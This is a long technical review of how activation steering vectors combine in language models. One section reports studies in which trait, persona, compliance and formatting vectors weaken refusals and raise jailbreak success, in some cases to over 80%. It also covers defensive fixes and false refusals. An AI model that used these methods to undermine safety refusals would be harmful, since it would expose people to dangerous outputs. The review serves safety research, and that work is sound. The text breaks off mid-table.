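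The screen gave the same label as the full set of steering tests for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). Giving every trait the most common label would have matched only 53% and 56%. Nine of the ten errors would only have led someone to run unnecessary steering tests on a trait that was natural. However, the two methods agree partly because both use the same cutoff of 70 for unsteered scores.

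The screen says something about pairs because all 40 pairs in which both traits collapsed combined two steerable traits. This suggests a rule that flags every such pair as risky. Applied to the 171 pairs in Qwen3-8B, the rule performs as follows:

| Failure to predict | Flagged pairs that failed | Failures that the rule flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits fall by more than 20 points | 40 of 120 (33%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
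| At least one trait falls by more than 20 points | 85 of 120 (71%) | 85 of 107 (79%) |

The rule is useful for avoiding total collapse, since none of the 51 pairs it predicted to be safe collapsed. It hardly helps predict whether a pair will keep both traits. It is right about 67% of the pairs, while always predicting a loss would be right about 63%.

These rates are also optimistic, because the rule was derived from the same pairs used to calculate them. A fair test would use another model, such as gpt-oss-20b, in which seven of the general traits are natural and seven are steerable. The rule therefore predicts that total collapse can occur in only 21 of the 91 pairs these traits form, but nobody has published a test of that prediction.

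### Cosine similarity and the interference score

Once two steering vectors exist, calculating their cosine similarity takes almost no compute. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the average similarity was higher for pairs that lost both traits than for pairs that kept both. It was lowest (−0.02) for pairs in which one trait dominated, so no single cutoff could sort the three outcomes well.

Cosine similarity is also hard to interpret without knowing how much a vector varies when researchers remake it from different data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) checked this for emotion vectors in a speech model by making each one twice, from separate groups of speakers. The two "angry" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprised" vectors from different speakers reached 0.60. For "happy", the margin over the nearest other emotion was only 0.01, while for "sad" it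 was 0.58. The emotions with a large margin were the ones steering could produce. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from making their vectors with the same speakers. Two text vectors made from the same questions could likewise share accidental content.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more developed measure, meant to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong in ordinary prompts without running those prompts. Their reasoning starts from the fact that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. If only a few concepts are active and there is no noise, a later layer could in theory recover them exactly, however similar their directions are. With noise, the layer is more likely to confuse concepts whose directions are close.

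For n directions, the interference score is

interference = the largest value, over directions i, of (1/n) × (sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over the other directions j)

Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.4 between directions A and B, −0.3 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. The absolute similarities involving A add up to 0.7, the largest total for any of the three directions, so the score is 0.7/3, or about 0.23. For two directions, the score is half the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

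The main test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. They recorded the activation at the last token of each single-step question and used the score to rank the two-step questions from most to least interference. They measured the quality of the ranking by roughly the average share of real failures among the top-ranked questions as the cutoff moves down the list. For a random ranking, this average equals the model's overall failure rate.

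| Model | Random ranking | Interference score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The score is clearly informative, but it only weakly predicts whether a model will answer any one question correctly. In Llama, its correlation with a correct answer was −0.21, or about 4% of the variance. The correlation exceeds 0.85 in magnitude only after averaging over large groups of questions. In a second task, recalling facts in ten languages, the score beat a random ranking in 29 of 30 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

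The prediction also depends heavily on how the activations are prepared. Lu and colleagues first subtract the average activation for each type of prompt. Without this step, the correlation in Llama changed sign, and the ranking did slightly worse than a random one.

Lu and colleagues didn't test steering vectors, and the score ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, which matters more for steering than for questions. *ORBIT*'s concise and expert vectors (−0.45) would get almost the same score as its casual and empathetic vectors (0.46), even though the first pair weaken each other and the second pair reinforce each other. Something similar may have happened with the questions. In OLMo and Qwen, accuracy wasn't consistently lowest at the very top of the ranking, and Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar concepts may help each other. A version for steering should probably keep the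 sign.

### Forecasts for one vector at a time

A pair can't express both traits if one of its vectors doesn't work, so forecasts for single vectors can rule out some pairs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer to get a token prediction. A concept's score at each layer is the share of prompts for which this prediction is right. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect in five models.

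A concept about continents scored about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the target's probability by less than 0.01. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted results in the Llama model almost as well, so the test can take very little compute.

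But Billa's method needs a single-token correct answer, which traits like warmth and sarcasm don't have. It also failed to predict which concepts would steer well when their tasks differed in format and number of answers (the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers a more suitable measure for such traits, the average cosine similarity between a steering vector and the individual activation differences it averages. If those differences point in many directions, no single vector represents them well.

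*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) predicts how cleanly a feature steers, not whether it works. Duan added 300 SAE features, one at a time, to each of four models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured stability and spread. Stability is whether a feature changes the logits in the same direction in different contexts, and spread is how many SAE features at a later layer move noticeably. Duan predicted both from statistics available before steering, including how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, how often other features are active with it, and how strongly it affects the logits directly.

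The predicted and measured values had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for spread. Duan then used the predictions to choose features and steered with them in new contexts. In GPT-2, the features with the best predictions were more stable and less prone to spread than those with the worst. In Llama-3.1-8B, they had about a quarter less spread for the same effect on the logits, but were not reliably more stable. The most informative statistic also differed between models, so anyone using this method on a new model would first have to fit it by steering with a few hundred features.

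Stability may matter more than spread when vectors are stacked. Wide spread needn't cause an interaction, because side effects can simply add. But an unstable vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to, and a second vector changes that activation, so unstable vectors should tend to interact more with other vectors. This is an inference, since Duan tested no combinations.

Over-steering is easier to predict once the model has written a few words. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters as under-steered, successful or over-steered. They trained a classifier to predict the label by comparing activations with and without steering over the first six tokens. For difference-in-means vectors and concepts it hadn't seen, the classifier scored about 0.72 on a scale from 0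 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. It identified 87% to 93% of over-steered replies, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful replies as under-steered.

Someone has to apply the vectors first, so this isn't strictly a forecast, but generating six tokens takes far less compute than generating a full reply and having a judge score it. In a search for a good steering strength, using the classifier found nearly all the successes of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. It could be especially helpful for pairs, where too much total steering is a likely cause of collapse. However, Fan and colleagues trained it on single vectors, and a pair may leave different traces.

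### What merged models reveal

The best test of predictions for pairs comes from task vectors, which change a model's weights instead of its activations. Zhu and colleagues scaled each of two task vectors to seven strengths from 0 to 1.2 and ran the model at all 49 combinations. They predicted the logits for each combination by adding the effects that the two vectors had separately at the same strengths. This prediction already accounts for cases where doubling a vector's strength doesn't double its effect, so any remaining error comes from combining the two vectors.

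Their interaction ratio divides this error by the total change in the model's output. On code prompts, the ratio for a code vector was below 0.5% when combined with a random direction, 2.5% with a maths vector, and 8.5% with a safety vector. Two code vectors from separate training runs had the highest ratio, 9.3%, although Zhu and colleagues had expected almost no interaction. Adding a second vector in nearly the same direction is much like doubling the first, so for similar vectors the ratio counts the curvature as interaction.

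From results on four tasks, Zhu and colleagues then predicted that two tasks they hadn't yet trained, summarisation and translation, would interact strongly with safety or general instructions and weakly with maths. This gave eight comparisons between a pair expected to interact strongly and one expected to interact weakly, and all eight came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt.

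That is less impressive than eight independent successes, because the comparisons involve only six pairs. If the task labels meant nothing, a perfect score would still occur one time in twelve. The closest comparison was also narrow, at 9.4% against 8.5%. And the predictions worked only on some prompts:

| Prompts | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Instructions, safety, summarisation | 8 on each |
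| Translation | 6 |
| Code | 4 |
| Maths | 3 |

The format of a prompt can hide an interaction. On 60 code prompts, the interaction ratio for code and safety was 6.9 percentage points higher than for code and maths. Putting the same prompts into the format used in training reduced the gap to 0.3 points, while an unfamiliar chat format increased it to 12.5. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger denominator, because each vector changes the output much more in the training format. A low ratio therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless merge. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which uses the same ratio, concludes that interference measured at the output does not track whether a merged model collapses.

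The most useful finding for steering may be that how tasks fared in earlier pairs predicted the results of new pairs at least roughly, while similarity between the weights or the training data did not. Steering vectors may be predictable in the same way, since in Zeng and colleagues' results anger, impoliteness and sarcasm recur in the destructive pairs, and talkativeness and conscientiousness in the constructive ones. Testing each new vector with three or four familiar ones might therefore be more informative than computing its cosine similarity with all of them.

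### Three hypotheses from conceptual combination

Research on how people combine concepts suggests forecasts based on what the traits mean. The following are hypotheses about steering, not findings.

The first hypothesis is that if two traits have incompatible attributes, one trait will dominate or block the other. For example, a humorous reply needs jokes that would spoil a sombre one. If Hampton's model of combined concepts such as "pet fish" carries over, the trait with more important attributes should usually win, and the combined text should lose the conflicting parts of the other. Judging by cosine similarity alone, neither trait should win, because overlap affects two vectors of equal length equally. The average cosine similarity of Zeng and colleagues' dominant pairs is near zero, which fits the hypothesis. However, pairs with strong positive and negative overlap could average to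 near zero, and unequal vector lengths could also produce a winner.

The second hypothesis is that traits on separate dimensions will combine almost additively, each keeping its strength, even if their vectors overlap. Expertise and conciseness should therefore combine well, because an expert answer can be short or long, just as a vegetable can be red or green. Cosine similarity instead predicts that they will weaken each other, because their vectors are opposed. The hypothesis may fail for this pair if the model links expertise with length, as people link a spoon's material with its size when they interpret "wooden spoon".

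The third hypothesis is that surprising social combinations will produce emergent traits. People who hear about a Harvard-educated carpenter invent a history that explains him. A model steered towards "monk" and "gambler" might similarly write about guilt or secrecy, even if neither vector alone raises those themes. Cosine similarity can't predict which trait will emerge, or distinguish a surprising pair from an ordinary one with the same overlap. This hypothesis is the most speculative of the three, because adding two vectors may not make a model produce explanations as people do.

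A limited search found no published experiment that tests any of these predictions with steering vectors. The closest match was the dataset from Song and colleagues, which tests combined concepts in ordinary prompts.

### An experiment to compare the forecasts

Incompatible traits will often have opposed vectors, so both forecasts will predict failure. An experiment has to find pairs of traits for which the forecasts disagree. Forty traits would give 780 pairs to choose from.

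Before any steering, one group of people would list the attributes of each trait and rate the importance of each attribute. A second group would judge whether a single text could have the important attributes of both traits. The experimenter would then choose 15 pairs for each row of this table. Vectors would count as opposed if their cosine similarity is below −0.3 and as nearly orthogonal if it is between −0.1 and 0.1.

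| Pairs | Forecast from cosine similarity | Forecast from concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible traits, nearly orthogonal vectors | Both traits survive | Both traits survive |
| Compatible traits, opposed vectors | Both weaken | Both traits survive |
| Incompatible traits, nearly orthogonal vectors | Both traits survive | One dominates |
| Incompatible traits, opposed vectors | Both weaken | One dominates |

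All the vectors would have the same length, and each trait's score under both vectors would be compared with its score under its own vector alone at the same strength. Strengths should be low enough that adding a random vector of equal length to the first vector, instead of the second one, barely changes the first trait's score or the coherence score. For each pair, the unsteered model should also be prompted to show both traits. If prompting succeeds where the vectors fail, the model can combine the traits and the steering caused the failure.

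Concept ratings and cosine similarity give different forecasts for compatible traits with opposed vectors, such as expert and concise, and for incompatible traits with nearly orthogonal vectors, so testing these pairs would show which forecast is better. The concept ratings can also be tested in a way that cosine similarity can't, because they predict which trait will dominate in each of the 30 incompatible pairs. Guessing would get 20 or more of the 30 right only about 5% of the time.

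Incompatible traits with nearly orthogonal vectors may be rare. If fewer than 15 of the 780 pairs fit this description, cosine similarity would be a good substitute for asking people which traits conflict, at least for the traits tested. The more expensive human ratings would then mainly add the raters' choice of which trait wins.

Testing for emergence would require 20 more pairs of social roles, ten surprising and ten ordinary, with cosine similarities matched between the two groups. People would name one new attribute for each pair beforehand, such as guilt for the gambling monk. The experimenter would then measure its log-odds in the usual four conditions. The interaction should be larger for the surprising pairs if surprise matters, and the same in both groups if only the overlap between vectors matters.

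## What happens to safety behaviour when other steering is added?

Adding a steering vector can weaken or strengthen the refusals a model learned in training, and it can change how well a separate safety vector works when applied with it. Several groups have measured the first effect, but very few have directly tested the second.

Most of these experiments report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Some send the requests as they are, and others also wrap them in a jailbreak. All the experiments use open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

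### Trait vectors and learned refusals

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The requests were either unaltered or placed inside one of two simple attack templates. The researchers chose vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights because none of these traits is explicitly about refusal.

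Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. The change was usually below 15 points for unaltered requests, but often above 30 points for requests with a template. A trait's meaning didn't reliably predict whether attack success would rise or fall. Sycophancy and openness generally raised it, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

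Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues summarised each vector's effect as a slope, the change in attack success per unit of steering strength:

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model:

slope ≈ γ₀ + γ₁ × (cosine similarity with the refusal direction)

A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing away from refusal make attacks more successful. These are the results for the template with the clearest effect:

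| Model | γ₁ | Variance in slopes explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | −37 | 87% |
| Gemma-7B | −82 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −125 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −181 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −193 | 88% |

In Qwen2.5-14B, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 should raise attack success by about 18 points more per unit of strength than an orthogonal vector.

The fit is strong in five of the six models, though the reported significance levels imply only about nine vectors per model. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because γ₁ grows with model size. This conclusion is less certain because they didn't scale the vectors to a common length. A longer vector moves the activations further at the same strength, so the steeper lines could partly reflect longer vectors.

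### Why removing the overlap helps only a little

If steering vectors damage safety because they overlap with the refusal direction, removing the overlap should restore safety. Li and colleagues therefore orthogonalised each vector against the refusal direction, keeping only the part at right angles to it.

The corrected vectors still changed attack success considerably. The average change, counting rises and falls alike, typically shrank by 15% to 25%, and by about 11% in the smallest model. For Qwen2.5-14B with the clearest template, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

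Overlap with the refusal direction explains over 85% of the differences between vectors, but removing it eliminates only about a fifth of their effect. This could happen if vectors that overlap with the refusal direction also tend to overlap with other directions that matter for safety. Cosine similarity would then predict which vectors are harmful even though the refusal direction accounted for only part of the harm.

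Other work supports this explanation. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that, in one Llama and one Qwen model, even five directions together didn't capture refusal in general contexts. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors by three methods and traced which connections inside the model carried their effects. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90%, and those found for one vector also worked for the others. A vector can therefore act through largely the same connections as the standard refusal direction while pointing in a mostly different direction.

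Li and colleagues removed the vector's component along the refusal direction, but they also suggest that later layers may recreate it when attention and the MLP transform the rest of the vector.

### Vectors with harmless aims

Developers often steer a model to make it more useful, and this can also weaken its refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless instructions to make one vector for compliance and another for replying in JSON, a data format. The vectors worked as intended in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. In Gemma, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON output rose from 69% to 81%.

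Both vectors also raised attack success on 400 harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B. This isn't very surprising, because that vector comes from contrasting refusals with compliant replies, so it is close to a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying, because that vector should affect only formatting, but it raised attack success in Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

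Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. Their figures for the JSON vector in Llama-2-7B cover all four conditions, which makes it possible to check for an interaction:

| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| JSON vector | 11.5% |
| Automated jailbreak | 77% |
| Both, if the effects add | 88.5% |
| Both, observed | 88.75% |

The effects add almost exactly in percentage points. In log-odds, the vector adds only 0.9 alongside the jailbreak, compared with at least 2.8 alone, assuming that zero successes in 400 requests means a true rate below 0.75%. The combination is more dangerous than either part, but the effects don't multiply on either scale.

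Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker refusals. First, steering changed the model's token probabilities most in the first few words of a reply. Those words largely determine whether the reply becomes a refusal, because the model continues what it has started. Second, steering shifted the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. If refusal depends on a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, then adding a steering vector v at strength α changes that sum by αw · v for every request, and requests near the boundary between refusing and complying cross first. About 60% of harmful requests crossed the boundary under each vector. But the researchers drew this boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, which distorts distances, so the exact percentage means little.

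They also tried to fix this by including harmful requests in the data for the compliance vector. In preliminary tests, the new vector weakened refusals less than the original and remained useful on harmless requests.

### Learning which direction to remove

A more thorough remedy is to search for the harmful part of a steering vector instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a single direction for this purpose, subtract the steering vector's component along it, and restore the vector's original length. They leave the language model unchanged.

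The training has three objectives:

- **Safety:** on harmful requests, words typical of refusals should be at least as likely as in the unsteered model.
- **Trait:** on prompts that elicit the trait, the output probabilities should stay close to those under the original vector.
- **False refusals:** on harmless requests, refusal words should be no more likely than in the unsteered model.

The first is the quantity to minimise, and the other two are limits:

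minimise L(safety), subject to L(trait) ≤ ε and L(false refusal) ≤ 0

Here ε is the amount of change in the trait's expression that the researchers will tolerate. To enforce the limits, the method minimises

L(safety) + λ₁(L(trait) − ε) + λ₂L(false refusal)

After each step, λ₁ rises if the trait has changed too much and falls if the change is within the limit, but it never goes below zero. λ₂ follows the same rule for false refusals. The researchers therefore don't have to choose fixed weights by hand, although this method doesn't guarantee the best solution.

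The tested vectors were for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, the three traits that responded best to steering. The table gives average attack success across these traits and seven conditions: unaltered requests, three attack templates used in training, and three automated attacks not used in training.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
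| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the refusal direction, and it preserved the vectors' effect on the traits. On average, the corrected vectors changed trait scores 105% as much as the originals in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% as much in Llama and 88% as much in Qwen2.5-14B. The lowest figure was about 75%, when steering Qwen2.5-14B towards the traits.

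Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. The results support this for these three traits, but the corrected vectors also strengthened refusals in both Qwen models, where average attack success fell below its unsteered level. The safety objective encourages this because it keeps rewarding extra refusal words after the model has returned to normal.

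Removing one direction from a steering vector is enough even if refusal involves several, because the steering vector is fixed. Whatever set of directions is removed from it, the part that disappears is itself a single vector, and removing that vector's direction alone gives the same result. When Li and Kasneci removed two directions from a power-seeking vector, attack success fell a little further than with one, but more than half of the trait effect disappeared. That difference must come from the solution that training reached, since removing a second direction can't produce any result that removing one couldn't.

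Each correction applies to one vector, so two corrected vectors could still interact when added together. Correcting their sum instead would require new training whenever the vectors or their strengths changed. Li and Kasneci did not test either approach.

### Combined traits and other kinds of safety

Adding several trait vectors can weaken refusals even if every trait sounds harmless. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for Big Five personality traits and tested the steered models on about 380 harmful requests. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B to be both conscientious and agreeable, it answered 81.8% of them unsafely, the worst result for any personality. When a prompt described the same personality instead, the model answered 3.8% unsafely.

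The high figure doesn't by itself show that the two vectors interact. Of the five traits, conscientiousness points furthest away from refusal in Llama, so its vector should weaken refusals even when applied alone. Steering towards other personalities was often dangerous too, with an average attack success of 61.8%. But overlap with refusal didn't explain the results of some multi-trait combinations in Qwen3.5-9B, which suggests that the traits interact in that model.

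The risk also depends heavily on the model. Under personality steering, attacks succeeded an average of 10.8% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 3.5% in Qwen3.5-27B, with little variation between personalities. A combination that passes a safety test in one model may therefore fail in another.

A combination of vectors with good trait scores may still be unsafe. Feng and colleagues found that their inventive and careless vectors could get past a model's safety constraints, and the effects of the inventive vector add almost perfectly with those of their nervous vector. They recommend testing combined vectors for safety before deployment.

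Refusing harmful requests is only one kind of safety behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered three models to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured the effects on 17 datasets, which also cover social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement. They summarise the side effects as

entanglement = √(average squared change in score on the datasets not targeted)

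If three untargeted scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. Squaring removes the sign, so improvements count as much as damage.

Entanglement was highest for social behaviour and moral or political judgement, and stayed below 2% for reasoning. Steering models to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. This steering severely affected explicit bias and everyday moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B, but had negligible effects on them in Qwen2.5-7B.

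Steering against one safety problem could cause another. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to contradict its source material less often, it became more willing to answer harmful requests and more explicitly biased, even with a method meant to limit side effects. Anyone combining a vector against hallucination with one for refusal should therefore measure how the hallucination vector affects refusals. Siu and colleagues steered towards one goal at a time, so their results can supply the separate effects for an additive prediction but can't test whether the prediction is right.

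### A safety vector beside another vector

A strong steering vector can cancel much of a safety vector's effect even if the two overlap only slightly. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of refusing a harmful request, which is log-odds of −2. A developer adds a refusal vector of length 1 at strength 4, and each unit added along its direction raises the log-odds by 1.

The developer also adds a friendly-tone vector of length 1 at strength 12. Its cosine similarity to the refusal vector is −0.18, the value Zhong and Li (2026) measured between refusal and a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. The tone vector therefore contributes 12 × −0.18 = −2.16 along the refusal direction, which cancels just over half of the refusal vector's contribution.

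| Steering | Push towards refusal | Log-odds of refusal | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Tone vector | −2.16 | −4.16 | 1.5% |
| Refusal vector | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Both | 1.84 | −0.16 | 46% |

The effects are perfectly additive in log-odds, but the tone vector lowers the refusal rate by about 10 percentage points alone and by 42 when combined with the refusal vector. A developer who tested only the tone vector and measured only percentages would badly underestimate the danger. At strength 4, the same tone vector would cancel only 18% of the push, and the model would still refuse 78% of the time.

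Only Zhong and Li seem to have tested such a pair directly and reported the refusal results separately. They added a compliant-persona vector at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a refusal vector at either layer 14 or a layer after 20. They sent each model 313 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model refused and how much useful harmful information its replies contained, as rated by GPT-4o from 0 to 3.

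| Vectors added | Llama refusals | Llama harmful information | Qwen refusals | Qwen harmful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 0.05 | 69.0% | 0.32 |
| Persona | 1.6% | 0.61 | 31.9% | 0.99 |
| Persona, refusal at layer 14 | 2.6% | 0.01 | 23.0% | 0.01 |
| Persona, refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 0.65 | 69.6% | 0.60 |
| Persona, refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 0.22 | 70.0% | 0.48 |

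The later refusal vectors restored refusals fully in Qwen and partly in Llama. But the refusal test only checks for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of a reply. In Llama, adding the vector at layer 22 brought back many of these phrases without reducing the harmful information. Adding the vector at a second layer reduced the harmful information, though not to the original level.

It is harder to tell whether the early refusal vector worked. The vector didn't restore refusals, and Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked 98% of Llama's replies as unsafe, but GPT-4o found almost no harmful information in them. Early steering may have damaged the text in a way that made one of these ratings unreliable.

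Zhong and Li conclude that the model still recognises a harmful request under the persona, but that the persona blocks the refusal in later layers. They rely most on an experiment that erased the persona direction. Erasing it at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, while erasing it at layer 18 had almost no effect. Both results are nearly inevitable because the persona vector is added at layer 20, so erasing at that layer removes it immediately, and erasing at layer 18 happens before it is added. Erasing the direction at layer 22 is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when a random direction was erased. This shows that the persona direction still carries the effect two layers later, but not that the persona leaves earlier stages of refusal intact.

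They also argue that a cosine similarity of −0.18 is too small for the persona to cancel refusal directly. That doesn't follow without knowing the vectors' lengths, as the worked example shows. Still, overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal vector restored refusals more fully in Qwen, where the overlap was larger (−0.28).

The interaction can't be calculated exactly because there is no condition with the refusal vector alone, but it can be bounded because refusal rates can't exceed 100%. Llama already refuses 97.4% of requests without steering, so the refusal vector alone could add at most 2.6 points, and additivity predicts a joint rate of no more than 4.2%. The observed rates of 42.8% and 65.5% are far higher. This large positive interaction may come mainly from the ceiling, which limits how much the refusal vector could raise the rate on its own.

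Other experiments have combined steering for safety behaviour with steering for language. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) steered a model towards unsafe replies and a chosen language at once, and Kang and colleagues combined language vectors with one that suppresses refusals. Neither result shows that a vector that strengthens refusals would still work in the same combinations. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* includes a refusal vector among its 126 language-behaviour pairs. Plain addition scored 49.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 72.4 for prompting, but this average combines refusal with 13 other behavioural directions.

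There is some reason to expect refusal vectors to combine well with others. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering lost only about 9% of its performance when they held the model's attention pattern (how much each token draws on the others) at its unsteered values. With a fixed pattern, attention adds up its inputs, apart from rescaling, so two vectors that don't change the pattern would not interact at that step. They could still interact in the MLP, and nobody has tested whether tone or persona vectors change the pattern.

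### False refusals

A vector that strengthens refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a lower attack success rate isn't always an improvement. Li and colleagues found that their vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which made attacks less successful, sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector made attacks more successful and reduced false refusals. Some of the apparent gains in safety may therefore come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

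Li and Kasneci show that an attempt to repair safety can easily cause this. They retrained their correction for the corrigibility vector in Llama-3.1-8B without one or both limits. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, with the trait scored from 0 to 10.

| Limits used in training | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.6 points | +1.8 | −1.8 points |
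| Trait only | +0.2 points | +1.5 | +13.2 points |
| False refusals only | −0.7 points | −1.3 | +9.8 points |
| Neither | −0.7 points | −4.2 | +50.4 points |

The last version ties for best on attack success, but it makes the model refuse about half of the harmless requests it would otherwise answer. With both limits, the method caused few false refusals in any of the three models. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, false refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

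Stacking vectors can also cause false refusals, because a refusal strength that suits one combination may be too high for another. In the worked example, the developer could offset the tone vector by raising the refusal strength from 4 to 6.16, which restores the net push of 4. Suppose a harmless request has log-odds of −7 for refusal without steering. With the net push of 4, the model would refuse it about 5% of the time. Switching off the tone vector would then raise the push to 6.16 and the false refusal rate to 30%. Replacing it with a tone vector whose overlap is +0.18 would raise the push to 8.32 and the rate to 79%.

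Zhong and Li found no false refusals on 50 harmless requests when they added the refusal vector at the later layers. But the requests were easy, such as explaining how a refrigerator works, and the compliant persona was always present, which counteracted refusal.

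## Which ways of combining vectors reduce interference?

A better way of combining steering vectors could address at least four causes of interference: the vectors may overlap, one may be longer than another, their total strength may be too great, or they may act on text that doesn't need steering. Averaging, steering at separate layers, conceptors and constrained ablation each help with some of these in some settings. Newer methods project, rotate or gate the vectors, and their developers have tested one another's methods.

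### Projecting out the overlap

Orthogonalising removes the overlap from only one of two vectors, so the result depends on which one stays whole.

Suppose a developer wants a model to be warm but not sycophantic. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the warmth vector is w = (1, 0) and the sycophancy vector is s = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The developer can remove the overlap from either one:

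s − 0.6w = (0, 0.8)

w − 0.6s = (0.64, −0.48)

The table shows what happens when the developer adds warmth and subtracts sycophancy.

| Vector kept whole | Total push | Push along warmth | Push along sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (plain addition) | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Warmth | (1, −0.8) | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Sycophancy | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1.00 |

The vector left unchanged has its full effect, and the other has almost none. Adding the vector (1, −2) would give both their full effect, but it is 2.5 times as long as the vector from plain addition.

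*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* combines orthogonalising with two other changes. The first limits the range of strengths. The researchers test each vector alone at many strengths and look for the interval where the trait rises steadily from its lowest to its highest score. For a power-seeking vector, this interval was roughly −0.6 to 0.5, which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

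The second change sets a trait's level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount:

h′ = h + (t − h · u)u

Here u is the unit vector in the trait's direction, and t is the target position along it. An activation already at the target is unchanged.

Setting two overlapping traits one after the other causes the same problem as in the table. Starting from (0, 0), setting warmth to 1 and then sycophancy to −1 gives (0.04, −1.28), while the reverse order gives (1, −0.8). The researchers avoid this by writing the activation as z₁w + z₂s plus a remainder, then setting z₁ and z₂ at the same time. The order no longer matters, and the remainder stays the same.

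However, separate coordinates don't guarantee separate effects. Setting them to 1 and −1 in the example gives w − s, the same as plain addition. Adding an amount to each coordinate is always identical to adding the original vectors. Any benefit must therefore come from setting levels instead of adding, or from the limits on strength.

The main experiments used pairs of traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The researchers measured how far one trait's average logit difference could move while they held the other trait at −1 or 1. These are averages for pairs with cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87:

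| Model and level of the other trait | Plain addition | Levels set in turn | Levels set together |
|---|---|---|---|
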